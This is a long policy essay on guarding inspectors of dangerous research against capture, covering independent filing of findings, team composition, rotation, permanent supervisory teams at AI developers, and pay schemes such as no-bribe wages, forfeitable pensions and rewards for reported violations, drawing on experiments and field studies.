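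An inspection agency could apply the same idea by having each inspector record her findings before the team discusses them and send a copy to an office that the team leader does not control. The leader could still write a joint report, but he could not suppress a finding he disliked. Any member who disagreed with the final version could file a dissent with the same office without asking permission. That office should not report to the inspectors' chief, because a corrupt chief could then suppress both the findings and the dissents.

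The drawback is more false alarms. If each inspector has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly reporting a serious violation, at least one of three will do so about 14 per cent of the time. A single dissent should therefore lead to a back-check (a second, independent inspection of the same facility) rather than an automatic shutdown. If the reported danger is immediate, the facility should still shut down automatically, because a few days' unnecessary closure does less harm than a serious accident.

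### Who should be on the team

Who is on a team also matters, though perhaps less than one might expect. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. All the auditors worked for one private company, which checked for violations such as child labour and blocked fire exits. The average audit found 6.5 violations.

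Practical training helped teams report more violations, with 0.14 more for each additional course that the best-trained member had taken, or about one more for every seven courses. A postgraduate degree made no significant difference. Teams with more experienced members also reported more violations, but each extra year of experience added less than the one before.

All-female teams reported about 6 per cent more violations than all-male teams, and mixed teams about 7 per cent more. The difference between all-female and mixed teams was not statistically significant. In interviews, auditors said that female factory workers spoke more openly to women, while some male managers found it easier to talk to men. Perhaps inspection teams in general should include people whom different staff will talk to. Teams also reported slightly fewer violations when a member had audited the factory before.

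The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, which makes these comparisons more credible than if it had sent its best auditors to the worst factories. The results on team size are harder to interpret because larger factories had larger teams. Short and colleagues also counted the violations auditors reported, without an independent check of the actual number.

Inspecting dangerous research requires more specialised knowledge than inspecting a garment factory. A team for a pathogen laboratory would need a microbiologist who has worked with similar agents and can tell whether an experiment is the one the laboratory registered. She should also be able to judge whether the laboratory's method of killing samples works, since that was the weak point in the anthrax case. An engineer would examine the ventilation and containment, and a security specialist would check the inventory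 and who has access to it. Laboratories that infect animals would also need a veterinarian, and those that store or design genetic sequences would need someone who can read the computer files.

At an AI developer, the team would need an engineer who has trained large models to read the training records and confirm that the model the company submitted for testing is the one it uses. A computer security specialist would find out who can copy the model's weights, the files of numbers that determine how it behaves. Specialists in the possible harms, such as a biologist or an expert on cyberattacks, would judge whether the model's answers could help an attacker. An experienced investigator would interview staff and compare their accounts with the company's internal messages.

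Specialisation, however, weakens the protection against bribery. A company usually knows which violation it wants to hide. If only one inspector can understand the training records, the company needs to bribe only that person, because the others can't contradict him even if they are honest. The probability of success then rises from 0.008 back to 0.2. At least two members should therefore be able to judge each critical subject, which would reduce the probability to 0.04 if they decide independently. A team of three can cover three subjects this way without adding members if each person is competent in a different two.

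## Rotating inspectors between facilities

A company that meets the same three inspectors every year has time to find out which of them it can influence. Rotation limits that time by moving inspectors to other facilities, either after a fixed period or by random assignment. But an inspector who leaves takes her knowledge of the site with her, and at a complicated facility her replacement may need that knowledge to find any violations.

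### Why bribes depend on continuing relationships

No court will enforce a bribe, so whoever goes first has to trust the other. If a laboratory pays an inspector $10,000 in advance to overlook a fault, she can keep the money and report the fault anyway. If it promises to pay afterwards, it can refuse once it has a clean report.

An inspector and a laboratory need less trust to arrange a bribe if they expect to meet again. An inspector who breaks her word this year will receive nothing next year, and a laboratory that doesn't pay can expect a strict inspection. Economists call this a repeated game, in which each side keeps an agreement because it would lose future benefits by breaking it. Rotation removes those benefits. It also makes offering a bribe riskier, because the laboratory doesn't know how a new inspector will react.

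Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, raises several doubts about this argument. Cities have bribed members of the International Olympic Committee to win the Games, although the two sides had no further dealings. In experiments, people often return favours to anonymous strangers in games they play only once. Rotation is also expensive, because officials need time to settle into each new job, and they need a broader education, which may mean higher salaries. It is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces bribery substantially. That is hard to measure in a real agency, because nobody can count the bribes and because agencies mostly adopt such reforms after a scandal, when their staff are being more careful anyway. The German government ordered regular rotation in sensitive posts in June 1998, before anyone had clear evidence that it worked.

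### A bribery game with fixed and changing partners

Abbink tested rotation at the University of Bonn in March 1999 with 54 participants, most of them students. Half played firms and half played officials, for 30 rounds, and the instructions never mentioned bribery. Each round had four steps:

1. The firm decided whether to offer the official between 1 and 9 talers, the game's currency. Making an offer cost it 2 talers, even if the official refused.
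2. The official accepted or rejected the offer. If she accepted, the experimenter tripled the amount.
3. After an accepted bribe, there was a 0.3 per cent chance that both players lost everything they had earned and had to stop playing.
4. The official chose between an honest decision and a favour to the firm. The favour cost her 6 talers, gave the firm 20 and took 3 from each of the 16 other people in the session.

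The table gives the results in talers when the firm offered either nothing or 6 talers and nobody lost their earnings.

| What happens | Firm | Official | The 16 others together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bribe, honest decision | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, honest decision | 28 | 54 | 0 |
| Bribe of 6, favour | 48 | 48 | −48 |

In a single round, an official who has accepted the bribe earns more by deciding honestly (54 talers) than by doing the favour (48), so a firm that foresees this will offer nothing. But suppose the same two people meet in every round, and the firm pays her 6 talers each time until she fails to do the favour, then never pays again. Taking the bribe and deciding honestly gains her 6 talers once but costs her 12 in each later round, when she receives 36 instead of 48. She therefore earns more by doing the favour if they will meet even once more. Strictly speaking, she should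 still decide honestly in the last round, the firm should expect this and stop paying before then, and by the same reasoning it should never pay at all, but the participants evidently didn't reason that far.

Abbink paired firms and officials at random in each round and compared the results with an earlier experiment in which 18 pairs stayed together throughout. With changing partners, firms offered an average of 1.65 talers per round, 44 per cent less than the 2.93 offered in fixed pairs. Officials did the favour in 14.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 43.3 per cent in fixed pairs, a fall of 67 per cent. Officials rejected bribes about as often under both arrangements, but those with changing partners were less likely to do the favour after receiving an offer.

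Firms also offered more after a favour than after an honest decision. Their average offer was 3.43 talers higher with fixed partners and still 1.20 talers higher with changing partners, even though the firm was then probably dealing with someone else. This suggests that a company that has successfully bribed one inspector will be more willing to try bribing the next, so rotation works less well in an agency where many inspectors are already corrupt.

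The experiment probably exaggerates what rotation can do in practice. Participants could not recognise each other, so a firm that met the same official twice did not know it. A real company knows its inspectors' names and can ask other companies about them. The comparison is also slightly weaker than it looks, because the fixed pairs had played in an earlier experiment and Abbink did not assign people at random to the two arrangements.

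Later experiments found that rotation affects officials and firms differently. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* (Bühren, 2020) reports bribery games run in both countries. Officials in both were less likely to return a favour to a stranger than to a fixed partner, and more likely to keep a stranger's money without doing anything for it. German firms seemed to expect this, since they bribed strangers less often and offered them less. Chinese firms' behaviour did not change significantly.

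Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Staff-rotation in Public Administration on the Decision to Bribe*, studied a game in which officials had committed to returning any bribe they accepted, so firms did not have to worry that an official would take their money and cheat. Rotation did not change the proportion of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. Rotation therefore seems to do more than make officials break their promises.

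In all three experiments, officials behaved less corruptly under rotation, but only Abbink's firms and Bühren's German firms offered less. Companies may therefore keep offering bribes even when an agency rotates its inspectors, so the agency should not use the number of offers its inspectors report to judge whether rotation is working.

### New inspectors in Florida restaurants

Rotation might also help where nobody is corrupt, because a newcomer may notice what a regular visitor has stopped looking for. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, studied this in Florida restaurant inspections between 2003 and 2010. Inspectors came unannounced and usually alone. Those who were new to a restaurant recorded 9.36 violations on average, 27 per cent more than the 7.38 recorded by those who had been there before. The number fell sharply on a new inspector's second visit and changed little on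 later visits.

Inspectors were not randomly assigned to the 427,000 inspections that Jin and Lee analysed, so the agency might have sent new inspectors to dirtier restaurants. But inspectors mostly worked near their homes, and restaurants often got a new one because an inspector had retired or the agency had hired more staff. The gap remained when Jin and Lee used only the changes of inspector that they could predict from local retirements and hiring.

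Jin and Lee offer two explanations. Restaurants learn what their inspector cares about. If she always checks the bathrooms but rarely the temperature of the food, the restaurant will clean the bathrooms and neglect the refrigerator until somebody else comes. Inspectors also pay less attention on later visits. A newcomer looks everywhere because she doesn't know where the problems are, while a returning inspector tends to go back to the problems she found last time. After allowing for differences in what inspectors look for, they found that new inspectors recorded 13 to 18 per cent more violations than their predecessors would have on a second visit, which they attribute to greater attention. This would account for about half to two-thirds of the original gap.

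Both explanations could apply to dangerous research. A pathogen laboratory that knows its inspector will count every vial can keep a perfect inventory and take less care over how it kills samples. An AI developer might likewise prepare carefully for the tests its usual inspector prefers. In both cases the facility follows the inspector's priorities instead of the rules, without offering her anything.

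Jin and Lee argue against capture as an explanation but did not test for it directly. Only 1.6 per cent of regular inspections led to a fine, and the average fine was $861, so the expected fine was about $14 per inspection. A separate branch of the agency set the fines, and restaurants could appeal. They also argue that a restaurant determined to bribe its inspector would do so on the first visit rather than wait for the second.

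This is a good argument against bribery as the explanation in Florida, but it doesn't carry over to an offshore platform, where a shutdown is far more expensive. It is also weaker against friendship as an explanation, since friendship costs a restaurant nothing and takes time to develop. The sharp fall on the second visit looks more like a loss of attention than a growing friendship. But the gap in critical violations rose from 32 per cent when the previous inspector had made one to three visits to 48 per cent when she had made ten or more, and gradual leniency could help explain that rise. Muehlenbachs and colleagues cite a 2011 draft of the Florida study as evidence of collusion between inspectors and restaurants, so researchers have interpreted the same pattern differently.

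Jin and Lee also used their estimates to simulate random assignment within each district. More than 80 per cent of inspections would then have had a new inspector, instead of 27 per cent, and inspectors would have recorded between 11 and 18 per cent more violations, depending on the type. The increase would have been 12 to 17 times as large if every inspector had been as strict as the strictest one, which shows how much a restaurant's recorded violations depended on its inspector. This isn't a reason to prefer training to rotation, because the strictest inspector may have been recording trivial faults and no known course would make everyone like her. Jin and Lee cite Feinstein (1989), who found large differences between inspectors of nuclear plants too, including some who performed poorly, and rotation at least ensures that no facility has the weakest inspector permanently.

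### The closure of the Corpus Christi office

Offshore platforms provide a test where violations are more expensive. When the Corpus Christi office closed in October 2003, the Lake Jackson office took over its area, and inspectors there visited more unfamiliar platforms. Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2013) used the closure to estimate what happens when inspectors and platform staff know each other less well. Their paper, *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence*, is an early draft of the Gulf study.

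Muehlenbachs and colleagues compared platforms in the combined area with those elsewhere in the Gulf, before and after the closure, using 21,689 inspections from 2000 to 2006. Before the closure, an inspector in the combined area had visited the same platform an average of 1.39 times in the previous five years; afterwards, the average was about 0.53. Orders to shut down a single component rose from 0.38 to 0.46 per inspection there but fell from 0.42 to 0.29 elsewhere. After adjusting for differences between platforms, operators and inspectors, they estimated that the closure had added 0.23 of these orders per inspection. The number of inspectors per team did not change significantly, so larger teams don't explain the increase.

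Neither warnings nor orders to shut down a whole platform changed significantly, however. When the researchers estimated the effect separately for each year, the increase in component orders was statistically significant only in 2009 and 2010, long after the closure. Besides reducing familiarity, the closure put platforms near Corpus Christi under a different office, whose managers and inspectors may simply have been stricter.

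The draft is inconsistent about safety. Its main estimates show 0.015 fewer accidents and spills per platform in the six months after an inspection, a statistically significant fall of about half the average. But its introduction and conclusion say familiarity had no significant effect on accidents or spills. Deaths and injuries did not change.

The 2015 revision of the study dropped familiarity from the title, the abstract and the stated aims, and counted an inspector's earlier visits only as background information. The abstract of the version Muehlenbachs and colleagues published in 2016 describes a study of team size. Authors drop results for many reasons, including lack of space, so this doesn't prove that the familiarity finding was wrong. But the finding should count for much less than the published results on team size, and it would be a mistake to cite it as established evidence that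 rotation makes inspectors stricter.

The 2015 revision's description of how the Gulf offices assigned inspectors may be more useful than the estimates. The lead inspector made sure that nobody inspected the same platform two years in a row, so the agency already had a simple form of rotation. But he usually left the forms for upcoming inspections in a common area, and inspectors picked the ones they wanted. An inspector could therefore inspect a platform where he had friends every other year.

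Even a stricter rule would not have solved the problem at Lake Charles, where many inspectors had known the company men since childhood. Moving an inspector to the next platform doesn't help much if he knows the crew there too. In 2011 the reorganised agency required staff in the Gulf districts to withdraw from dealings with companies where they had relatives or had previously worked. About 30 per cent of them withdrew from at least one company that year, according to a news report cited by Muehlenbachs and colleagues. An agency that recruits locally may therefore have far fewer inspectors available to rotate than it employs.

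### How long inspectors stay in practice

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepts close contact between inspectors and plants because it gives inspectors detailed knowledge. Its resident inspectors work at one plant every day, so they can learn which pump has a history of trouble and notice when a routine changes. But they also see the plant's staff far more often than they see their own managers. To limit the risk that they become too close to the staff, the commission limits resident inspectors to seven years at one plant, though that is still long enough to form friendships or make a corrupt deal.

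The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which verifies that countries are complying with the international ban on them, generally employs inspectors for no more than seven years. A nuclear inspector who reaches his limit at one plant can move to another, but a chemical weapons inspector has to leave the organisation, which loses his experience. If departures are spread evenly, the organisation has to replace about one inspector in seven every year. The limit also sends inspectors looking for other work, perhaps in the industry they inspected. It changes the pay needed to keep them honest, because a job that will soon end is worth less to them.

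Limiting the length of each posting is a better way to keep inspectors from becoming familiar with a particular site than limiting their total service, because it separates them from the site without forcing experienced people to leave. If the worry is that the whole agency will come to think like the industry, limiting total service makes more sense because it regularly brings in outsiders.

Banks raise the same difficulty as nuclear plants, although their records matter more than their buildings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the main US bank regulators, keeps examiners permanently at the offices of large banks, while British regulators generally don't. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office concluded that the US regulator could do more to address the risk of capture when supervising large banks. One of the standard remedies is to move examiners to another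 bank every few years, but this loses some of the knowledge that the permanent posting was meant to provide.

The share of working time lost to rotation depends on how long a newcomer takes to learn the site. Suppose an inspector needs six months before she can work effectively at a new laboratory. With two-year postings she spends a quarter of her time learning, and with seven-year postings about 7 per cent. If she needs only two weeks, she spends less than 4 per cent of her time learning even with one-year postings.

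In Florida, inspectors new to a restaurant recorded more violations despite knowing nothing about it. But a restaurant inspector checks 55 fairly simple items and can see most of the kitchen in one visit. Inspecting research depends much more on knowing what the laboratory was doing before. Neither the Florida study nor the Gulf study measures what an agency loses when someone with that knowledge leaves.

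### The case for keeping supervisors at one AI company

Some advocates of AI regulation want supervisors who know one company thoroughly. In 2025 Peter Wills argued that governments should supervise the developers of the most capable AI models much as they supervise large banks. In one version of this idea, which supporters call dedicated continuous supervision, a permanent team oversees a single company and receives information from it throughout the year. The team can demand almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff, but it need not work in the company's offices. In 2014 the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies.

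Supporters of permanent inspection teams argue that companies can easily prepare for standard tests at predictable times, but not for a team that can ask about anything. AI companies are also complicated and change quickly. The greatest dangers may come from models that a company uses internally for research, so inspections timed to product releases could come too late. A permanent team for each company is expensive, but a government could afford it because only a handful of US companies train models at the highest level.

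A long relationship also gives both the company and its supervisors reason to behave well. If the company hides a failed test and the supervisors find out, they can make its next year much more difficult by investigating more deeply. If the supervisors make unreasonable demands, the company can become less helpful.

When a supervisor and a company expect to meet again, the supervisor can get honest answers more easily, but the company can also trade a favour for a lenient report more safely. Rotation weakens both effects. An agency that moves its staff every few months may prevent corrupt bargains but still learn very little, because nobody at the company has any reason to tell a supervisor who will soon leave about a problem that isn't yet in the records.

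Supporters of dedicated supervision accept that it increases the risk of capture. Supervisors have wide discretion over what to investigate and how severely to respond, and much of their work is confidential, so outsiders would find it hard to notice if they became lenient. The remedies Wills lists include moving supervisors to another institution at least every five years, doing more of the work away from the company's offices, having outsiders review the supervisors' conclusions, and appointing someone to argue against the team's view.

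A five-year limit may be too long for supervisors of AI companies. A nuclear plant keeps much of its equipment for decades, so an inspector's knowledge of it stays useful. An AI company can replace its leading model several times during one posting, and knowledge of the old model soon becomes outdated. The supervisor would still know who makes decisions and where the company keeps its records, but a newcomer could probably learn that in months. If so, an agency could move its supervisors every two or three years without losing much more expertise than it would under a five-year limit. This is a guess, because no government has yet supervised AI companies in this way for long enough to test it.

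Wills also recommends examining one issue across several companies. For example, a small group might spend two months looking at how every major developer protects its model weights. Each company would be inspected by people new to it without losing its permanent team, and the group could compare the permanent teams' judgements. If one team had accepted a weak safeguard that all the others rejected, someone would have to explain why.

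Another of his remedies is to give several agencies overlapping responsibility, so that a company would have to win over more than one. But each agency may rely on the others to check, as inspectors in a large team may, so overlap works best if each agency has to reach its own conclusion on the most serious risks before it sees the others' reports.

### Fixed terms, random assignment and staggered replacement

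With a fixed term, everyone knows when an inspector will leave, so she can plan her life and the agency can train a successor. But the company also knows from the start that an inspector with a seven-year posting is worth cultivating. A corrupt bargain should become less secure towards the end of the term, when she has few future bribes to lose by breaking it, unless the company has offered her something afterwards, such as a job. An agency could make planning harder by setting only a maximum term and moving inspectors at random times before it ends.

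Assigning inspectors at random for each visit interferes most with a continuing bargain, but only if the agency has enough inspectors. In Abbink's game, the official gained 6 talers by cheating and lost 12 each time she missed a later bribe, so she would keep the bargain if she expected more than 0.5 further meetings on average. An inspector who will visit the same facility every year for the next five years expects five meetings. If the agency instead picks one of ten inspectors at random each year, she expects only 5 × 1/10 = 0.5 meetings, and keeping the bargain is no better than cheating. If the agency has only three qualified inspectors, she expects 5 × 1/3, or about 1.7 meetings, and keeping the bargain is better than cheating.

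The exact numbers depend on the payoffs in the game, and the calculation ignores the risk of punishment. But a small pool of inspectors has the same kind of effect whatever the exact numbers, and this matters particularly for dangerous research. A country may have dozens of people who can inspect ventilation but only three who can judge an experiment with a rare pathogen, and the company will soon know all three. The agency could borrow specialists from other agencies or countries, though they would need security clearance and legal authority to enter the site.

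The draw also has to be secure. If inspectors can swap assignments or choose from a pile, as they did in the Gulf, those with friends at a facility can arrange to inspect it. An office outside the inspectors' chain of command should therefore make the draw and record any later changes and the reasons for them. It should give the facility the inspectors' names as late as security checks allow.

Staggered replacement preserves more knowledge than replacing the whole team at once. Suppose three inspectors each serve six years at one facility. If all three start together, they are all new in the first year, and a company that corrupts them early may be safe until the sixth. If the agency instead replaces one member every two years, two people who know the site can always teach the newcomer, and a corrupt team has to deal with an outsider within two years. If each newcomer has a 20 per cent chance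 of going along with the corrupt arrangement, the arrangement has a 4 per cent chance of surviving two replacements. A supervisor with a larger team, such as 15 people at one AI company, could meet a five-year limit by replacing three of them each year.

These figures again assume that newcomers decide independently, but a junior inspector may adopt her colleagues' habits. The Florida results suggest that inspectors look hardest on their first visit, so the agency could have a newcomer inspect the facility before she learns what her colleagues concluded. She would have its plans and technical records, and would file her findings before discussing the site with them. Afterwards they can explain what she misunderstood, and she can ask why they hadn't reported the problems she found.

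For a handful of AI companies, the best arrangement is probably a permanent team at each company, with members replaced at staggered times and occasional visits by people from outside the team. Random assignment alone would send the same few specialists back to each company too often, and they would carry commercial secrets between competitors every few months. Longer postings reduce both problems. With five companies and five-year postings, a supervisor could work for 25 years without returning to a company she had left.

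## What inspectors are paid

Rotation makes it harder for an inspector and a company to keep up a corrupt arrangement, but a company may need only one lenient report and be willing to pay a great deal for it. High pay could help, because a well-paid inspector loses more if her agency catches her taking a bribe and dismisses her. An agency also needs high pay to recruit people who could earn more at the companies they inspect.

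### The no-bribe wage

The standard analysis comes from Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*. Suppose an inspector earns w a year and could earn w₀ in her next-best job. A laboratory offers her a bribe, b, to ignore a violation. If she accepts, the agency will find out and dismiss her with probability p.

Dismissal would cost her w − w₀ in every year she would otherwise have served. Money that arrives in ten years is worth less to her than money today, so let A be the present value of one dollar a year over her remaining service. Dismissal then costs her A × (w − w₀), and the expected cost of taking the bribe is p times that amount. She refuses if

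p × A × (w − w₀) ≥ b

The smallest premium over her next-best wage, w₀, that satisfies this condition is b / (p × A), and the no-bribe wage is w₀ plus that premium. Suppose the bribe, b, is $1 million and she has ten years left in the job. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, A is about 7.7. If the agency catches one corrupt inspector in five, the premium is $1 million / (0.2 × 7.7), or about $650,000 a year. If it catches four in five, the premium is about $160,000 a year.

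This calculation assumes that she keeps the bribe even if the agency catches her. The economist Benjamin Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, derives a version in which she loses it and the job lasts for a single period. She is then indifferent when her honest wage equals what she can expect if she takes the bribe:

w = p × w₀ + (1 − p) × (b + w)

This rearranges to w − w₀ = b × (1 − p) / p. Deterring a $1 million bribe requires a premium of $4 million when p is 0.2 and $250,000 when p is 0.8. These figures are high because she has only one period's pay to lose. Spread over ten years at 5 per cent, they fall to about $520,000 and $32,000 a year. Confiscating bribes cuts the premium by four-fifths if the agency catches most offenders, but only modestly if it rarely catches anyone.

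Many inspectors would refuse a bribe even if they would profit from it. In their review of the evidence, *Corruption in Developing Countries*, Olken and Pande (2012) allow for this by adding a personal cost of dishonesty. If taking a bribe would trouble an inspector as much as losing $400,000, an offer of $1 million tempts her about as much as $600,000 would tempt someone without scruples.

If pay and the risk of detection are too low to prevent bribery, the job is worth most to people who don't mind taking bribes, so they are more likely to apply. An agency that has tolerated corruption for years may therefore employ more of them, and pay that prevents bribery at another agency may not be enough to prevent it there.

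### Detection as a substitute for pay

Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 reduces the premium in the ten-year example by about $485,000 a year for each inspector. An agency would save money if it could achieve this for less than that through any combination of back-checks, financial disclosure and protection for informants. These measures would probably also be easier to defend in public than paying every inspector an extra $650,000.

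But p is the probability that a corrupt inspector loses her job, which can be much lower than the probability that somebody checks her work. Olken's experiment in Indonesian villages, described by Olken and Pande, shows the difference. Some villages about to build a road learned that government auditors would certainly examine the project. In the others, the chance of an audit was 4 per cent. Engineers later dug samples from the roads to estimate their real cost, and compared this with what the villages claimed to have spent.

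Making an audit certain reduced the missing money by about 8 percentage points, from roughly 28 to 19 per cent of spending. Some theft continued, partly because the auditors seldom found evidence that would support a prosecution. They reported at least one fault in 90 per cent of villages, but most of the faults were in paperwork, such as missing receipts. Local officials also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, and the auditors did not check hiring. An inspection agency could have the same problem if it reviewed every report but couldn't tell an honest error from one an inspector was bribed to make.

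The chance of detection also depends on an inspector's colleagues. In one of Olken's illustrations, the probability of being caught equals the share of officials who are honest, because only honest officials report the others. Under his single-period formula, a premium of about $111,000 is enough to deter a $1 million bribe if one inspector in ten is corrupt, but $1 million is needed if half are. A $200,000 premium works only while fewer than one in six are corrupt. A temporary pay rise or crackdown could therefore have a lasting effect if it brought the corrupt share below that point.

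### The last years of service

The required premium rises as an inspector nears the end of her service, because she has fewer years of pay to lose. The table shows the yearly premium needed to deter a $1 million bribe at 5 per cent interest, assuming she keeps the bribe even if she is caught.

| Years of service left | One in five caught | Half caught | Four in five caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $650,000 | $260,000 | $160,000 |
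| 5 | $1.15 million | $460,000 | $290,000 |
| 2 | $2.69 million | $1.08 million | $670,000 |
| 1 | $5.25 million | $2.10 million | $1.31 million |

A limit on total service, like the seven years for chemical weapons inspectors, brings every inspector to the bottom row sooner. An agency is unlikely to multiply salaries by eight for inspectors who are about to leave, so it needs another way to give them something to lose.

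A pension that the inspector forfeits if the agency proves she took a bribe would deter her throughout her service. Suppose the agency pays the $650,000 premium into a fund each year instead of adding it to her salary. The fund earns 5 per cent, and she receives it only after ten honest years. On her first day she stands to lose ten future payments, worth about $5 million at that point. On her last day she stands to lose the whole fund, by then just over $8 million. A one-in-five chance of losing at least $5 million outweighs the $1 million bribe, whereas the same money paid as salary would deter her only at the start. If the agency also waits several years after she leaves before it pays, she can still lose the money over an offence discovered during her retirement.

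The agency cannot finance such a pension just by holding back part of an ordinary salary. If an inspector's pay over the whole ten years, pension included, is worth no more than she could earn elsewhere, she loses nothing by being dismissed on the first day. *Workers' Trust Funds and the Logic of Wage Profiles* (Akerlof and Katz, 1989) studies this problem for employees in general and shows that pay that rises with age is not a perfect substitute for a bond the worker posts when hired. In several of the paper's cases, the best arrangement without a bond pays more in total than the market requires.

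According to Olken, Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the extra pay by charging each inspector an entry fee equal to the premium, so that over the whole job she earned only the market wage. The premium would then cost the government nothing, so in theory it could raise the premium as high as it liked and almost stop checking on inspectors. But Olken points out that a government that had collected large entry fees would be tempted to dismiss people without cause. Also, few microbiologists could pay $5 million in advance.

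A forfeitable pension creates a similar temptation, since an agency that dismissed an inspector just before her tenth anniversary would save $8 million. An independent tribunal should therefore decide whether she has committed an offence, and the agency should not keep any pension she forfeits. A company whose facility she has just closed also has a motive to accuse her falsely of bribery, which could lose her the $8 million.

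Private employers seem to find large forfeits difficult too. They spend a lot on monitoring their staff, although simple economic theory predicts that they would spend little and impose enormous penalties on the few offenders they caught. *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle* attributes the heavy monitoring mainly to legal limits on penalty clauses in contracts and to the damage harsh punishment does to morale. Both would probably apply to inspectors, so a forfeitable pension can only partly make up for weak detection.

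*Corporate Heroin*, which examines cheating by employees who are about to leave, describes a stranger remedy, in which firms encourage their staff to spend freely because people with few savings depend on keeping their jobs. This would be a bad idea for inspectors, because being short of money would give them more to fear from dismissal but also more reason to take a bribe.

### Rewards for reported violations

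An agency could instead pay inspectors for what they find. An inspector who takes a bribe to hide a violation loses the reward for reporting it, so the company has to offer a larger bribe. The reward also gives her a reason to look harder for violations, which a high salary alone doesn't.

Polinsky and Shavell (2001), in *Corruption and optimal law enforcement*, calculate how large an inspector's reward must be to prevent bribery. A bribe gives the company and the inspector a joint gain equal to the fine avoided minus the reward she gives up. They will agree on a bribe if this gain exceeds the penalties they expect for bribery. Suppose a laboratory faces a fine of $10 million, and investigators uncover one bribe in ten. The penalties for a discovered bribe are $10 million for the laboratory and $1 million for the inspector. The expected penalties are then 0.1 × $11 million, or $1.1 million,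 so a reward of $8.9 million is enough to prevent the bribe.

A reward of that size gives the inspector a strong reason to invent violations. If investigators expose half of all false reports, and an exposed inspector loses the reward and pays $1 million, inventing a violation is profitable on average whenever the reward exceeds $1 million. She can also threaten to report an innocent laboratory unless it pays her, and the laboratory may pay because the threat is believable. Polinsky and Shavell call the false report "framing" and the demand for money "extortion".

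Both practices harm the innocent and weaken the law, because a laboratory that may have to pay even if it follows the rules gains less by following them. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, breaking the law adds an expected cost of $1,100 if nobody is corrupt, but only $539 when there is both bribery and extortion.

The best reward in their model is therefore either a low one, which prevents framing but allows some bribery, or a high one, which prevents bribery but allows some extortion. They also conclude that the state should not punish extortion, because an inspector who cannot safely extort money may file a false report instead. They accept that different assumptions could change this conclusion.

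Preventing bribery no longer conflicts with preventing framing if false reports are easy to expose. If investigators in the example exposed nine in ten false reports, inventing a violation would pay only with a reward above $9 million, so the $8.9 million reward would prevent both. This suggests paying rewards for violations that a second inspector can verify, such as an unregistered vial in a freezer or a copy of a model on an unauthorised computer. Rewards are riskier for violations that are a matter of judgement, as many of the most serious ones in research are, for example whether an experiment was more dangerous than the laboratory had declared.

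*Corruptible Law Enforcers* (Mookherjee and Png, 1995) analyses how to pay an inspector who monitors a factory's pollution and might take bribes from it. It finds that a higher penalty for corruption can increase pollution, because an inspector who searches for violations in the hope of a bribe would then search less. It concludes that bribery is an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and that society should eliminate it. An agency that cracks down on bribes should therefore give inspectors another reason to do thorough work.

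Some proposals would pay inspectors by results. One, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, draws on Becker and Stigler's argument and would give bank examiners performance pay. It is hard to choose which results to reward. An inspector who earns money for each violation loses income if facilities become safer. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a theoretical study of enforcers who receive a reward for each detection, finds that they may not monitor intensively for this reason. An inspector paid this way would also have reason to report ten faulty door signs rather than pursue one difficult investigation. A bonus for serious violations confirmed by a back-check would avoid some of these problems, but serious violations are rare, so a good inspector might go years without a bonus.

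### Evidence on wages and corruption

Olken and Pande found relatively little evidence on whether higher government pay reduces corruption. They cite Van Rijckeghem and Weder (2001), who compared 31 low-income countries. Doubling government pay relative to manufacturing pay was associated with an improvement of only half a point on a corruption index that runs from 0 to 6. Van Rijckeghem and Weder thought that the pay needed to eliminate corruption would be unrealistically high, but they had to extrapolate because their data included no countries with high public salaries.

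Even the half-point may not be an effect of pay. Some governments pay officials less than the market wage because they expect them to collect bribes, so corruption can cause low pay as well as result from it. The index also measures corruption as businesspeople perceive it, and perceptions can be poor evidence. In the Indonesian road projects, a 10 per cent increase in missing money made villagers only 0.8 per cent more likely to report any corruption.

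The most useful study for inspection agencies is *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2003), which examines a crackdown that the city of Buenos Aires began in its public hospitals in 1996. The study compares the prices that hospitals paid for basic supplies that did not vary in quality. A hospital that overpays for an identical product may have a purchasing officer who shares the difference with the supplier. Prices fell by 15 per cent in the first nine months, then rose as auditing became less intense, but stayed about 10 per cent below their original level.

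Di Tella and Schargrodsky then compared each purchasing officer's salary with what someone with the same characteristics could expect to earn. Before accounting for changes in auditing, they found no relationship between this premium and prices. In the first phase of the crackdown, better-paid officers reduced prices slightly more than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. It became significant in the second phase, when officers who earned 10 per cent more than expected had reduced prices by roughly 2.4 per cent more.

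This is what the no-bribe formula predicts. If nobody checks, p is close to zero and no realistic salary prevents bribery. If auditors check nearly everything, most officers are afraid to cheat whatever they earn. Pay matters most in between, where most inspection agencies presumably operate. But the evidence is thin. There are only 544 price observations, and the result only just reaches significance in one of two periods. Nobody assigned salaries at random, so better-paid officers may simply have been better at finding bargains once their managers started to care. In his lecture, Olken calls the result perhaps convincing but probably not the last word.

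A study from India supports the idea behind the formula, that officials consider what they would lose in future. Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2010), cited by Olken and Pande, examined a public employment programme that paid workers by the day on some projects and by the amount of work done on others. Officials could steal from both, for example by claiming wages for days nobody had worked. When the daily wage rose, officials could expect to steal more from the daily-wage projects in future, and theft per day from the other projects fell by 80 per cent. The officials apparently became more careful because they had more to lose.

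They stood to lose the chance to steal, though. An inspector who receives a steady income from one company may likewise refuse bribes from others to protect that income. Her record would look good at most of the facilities she visits, so an agency that judged her by it would miss the corruption.

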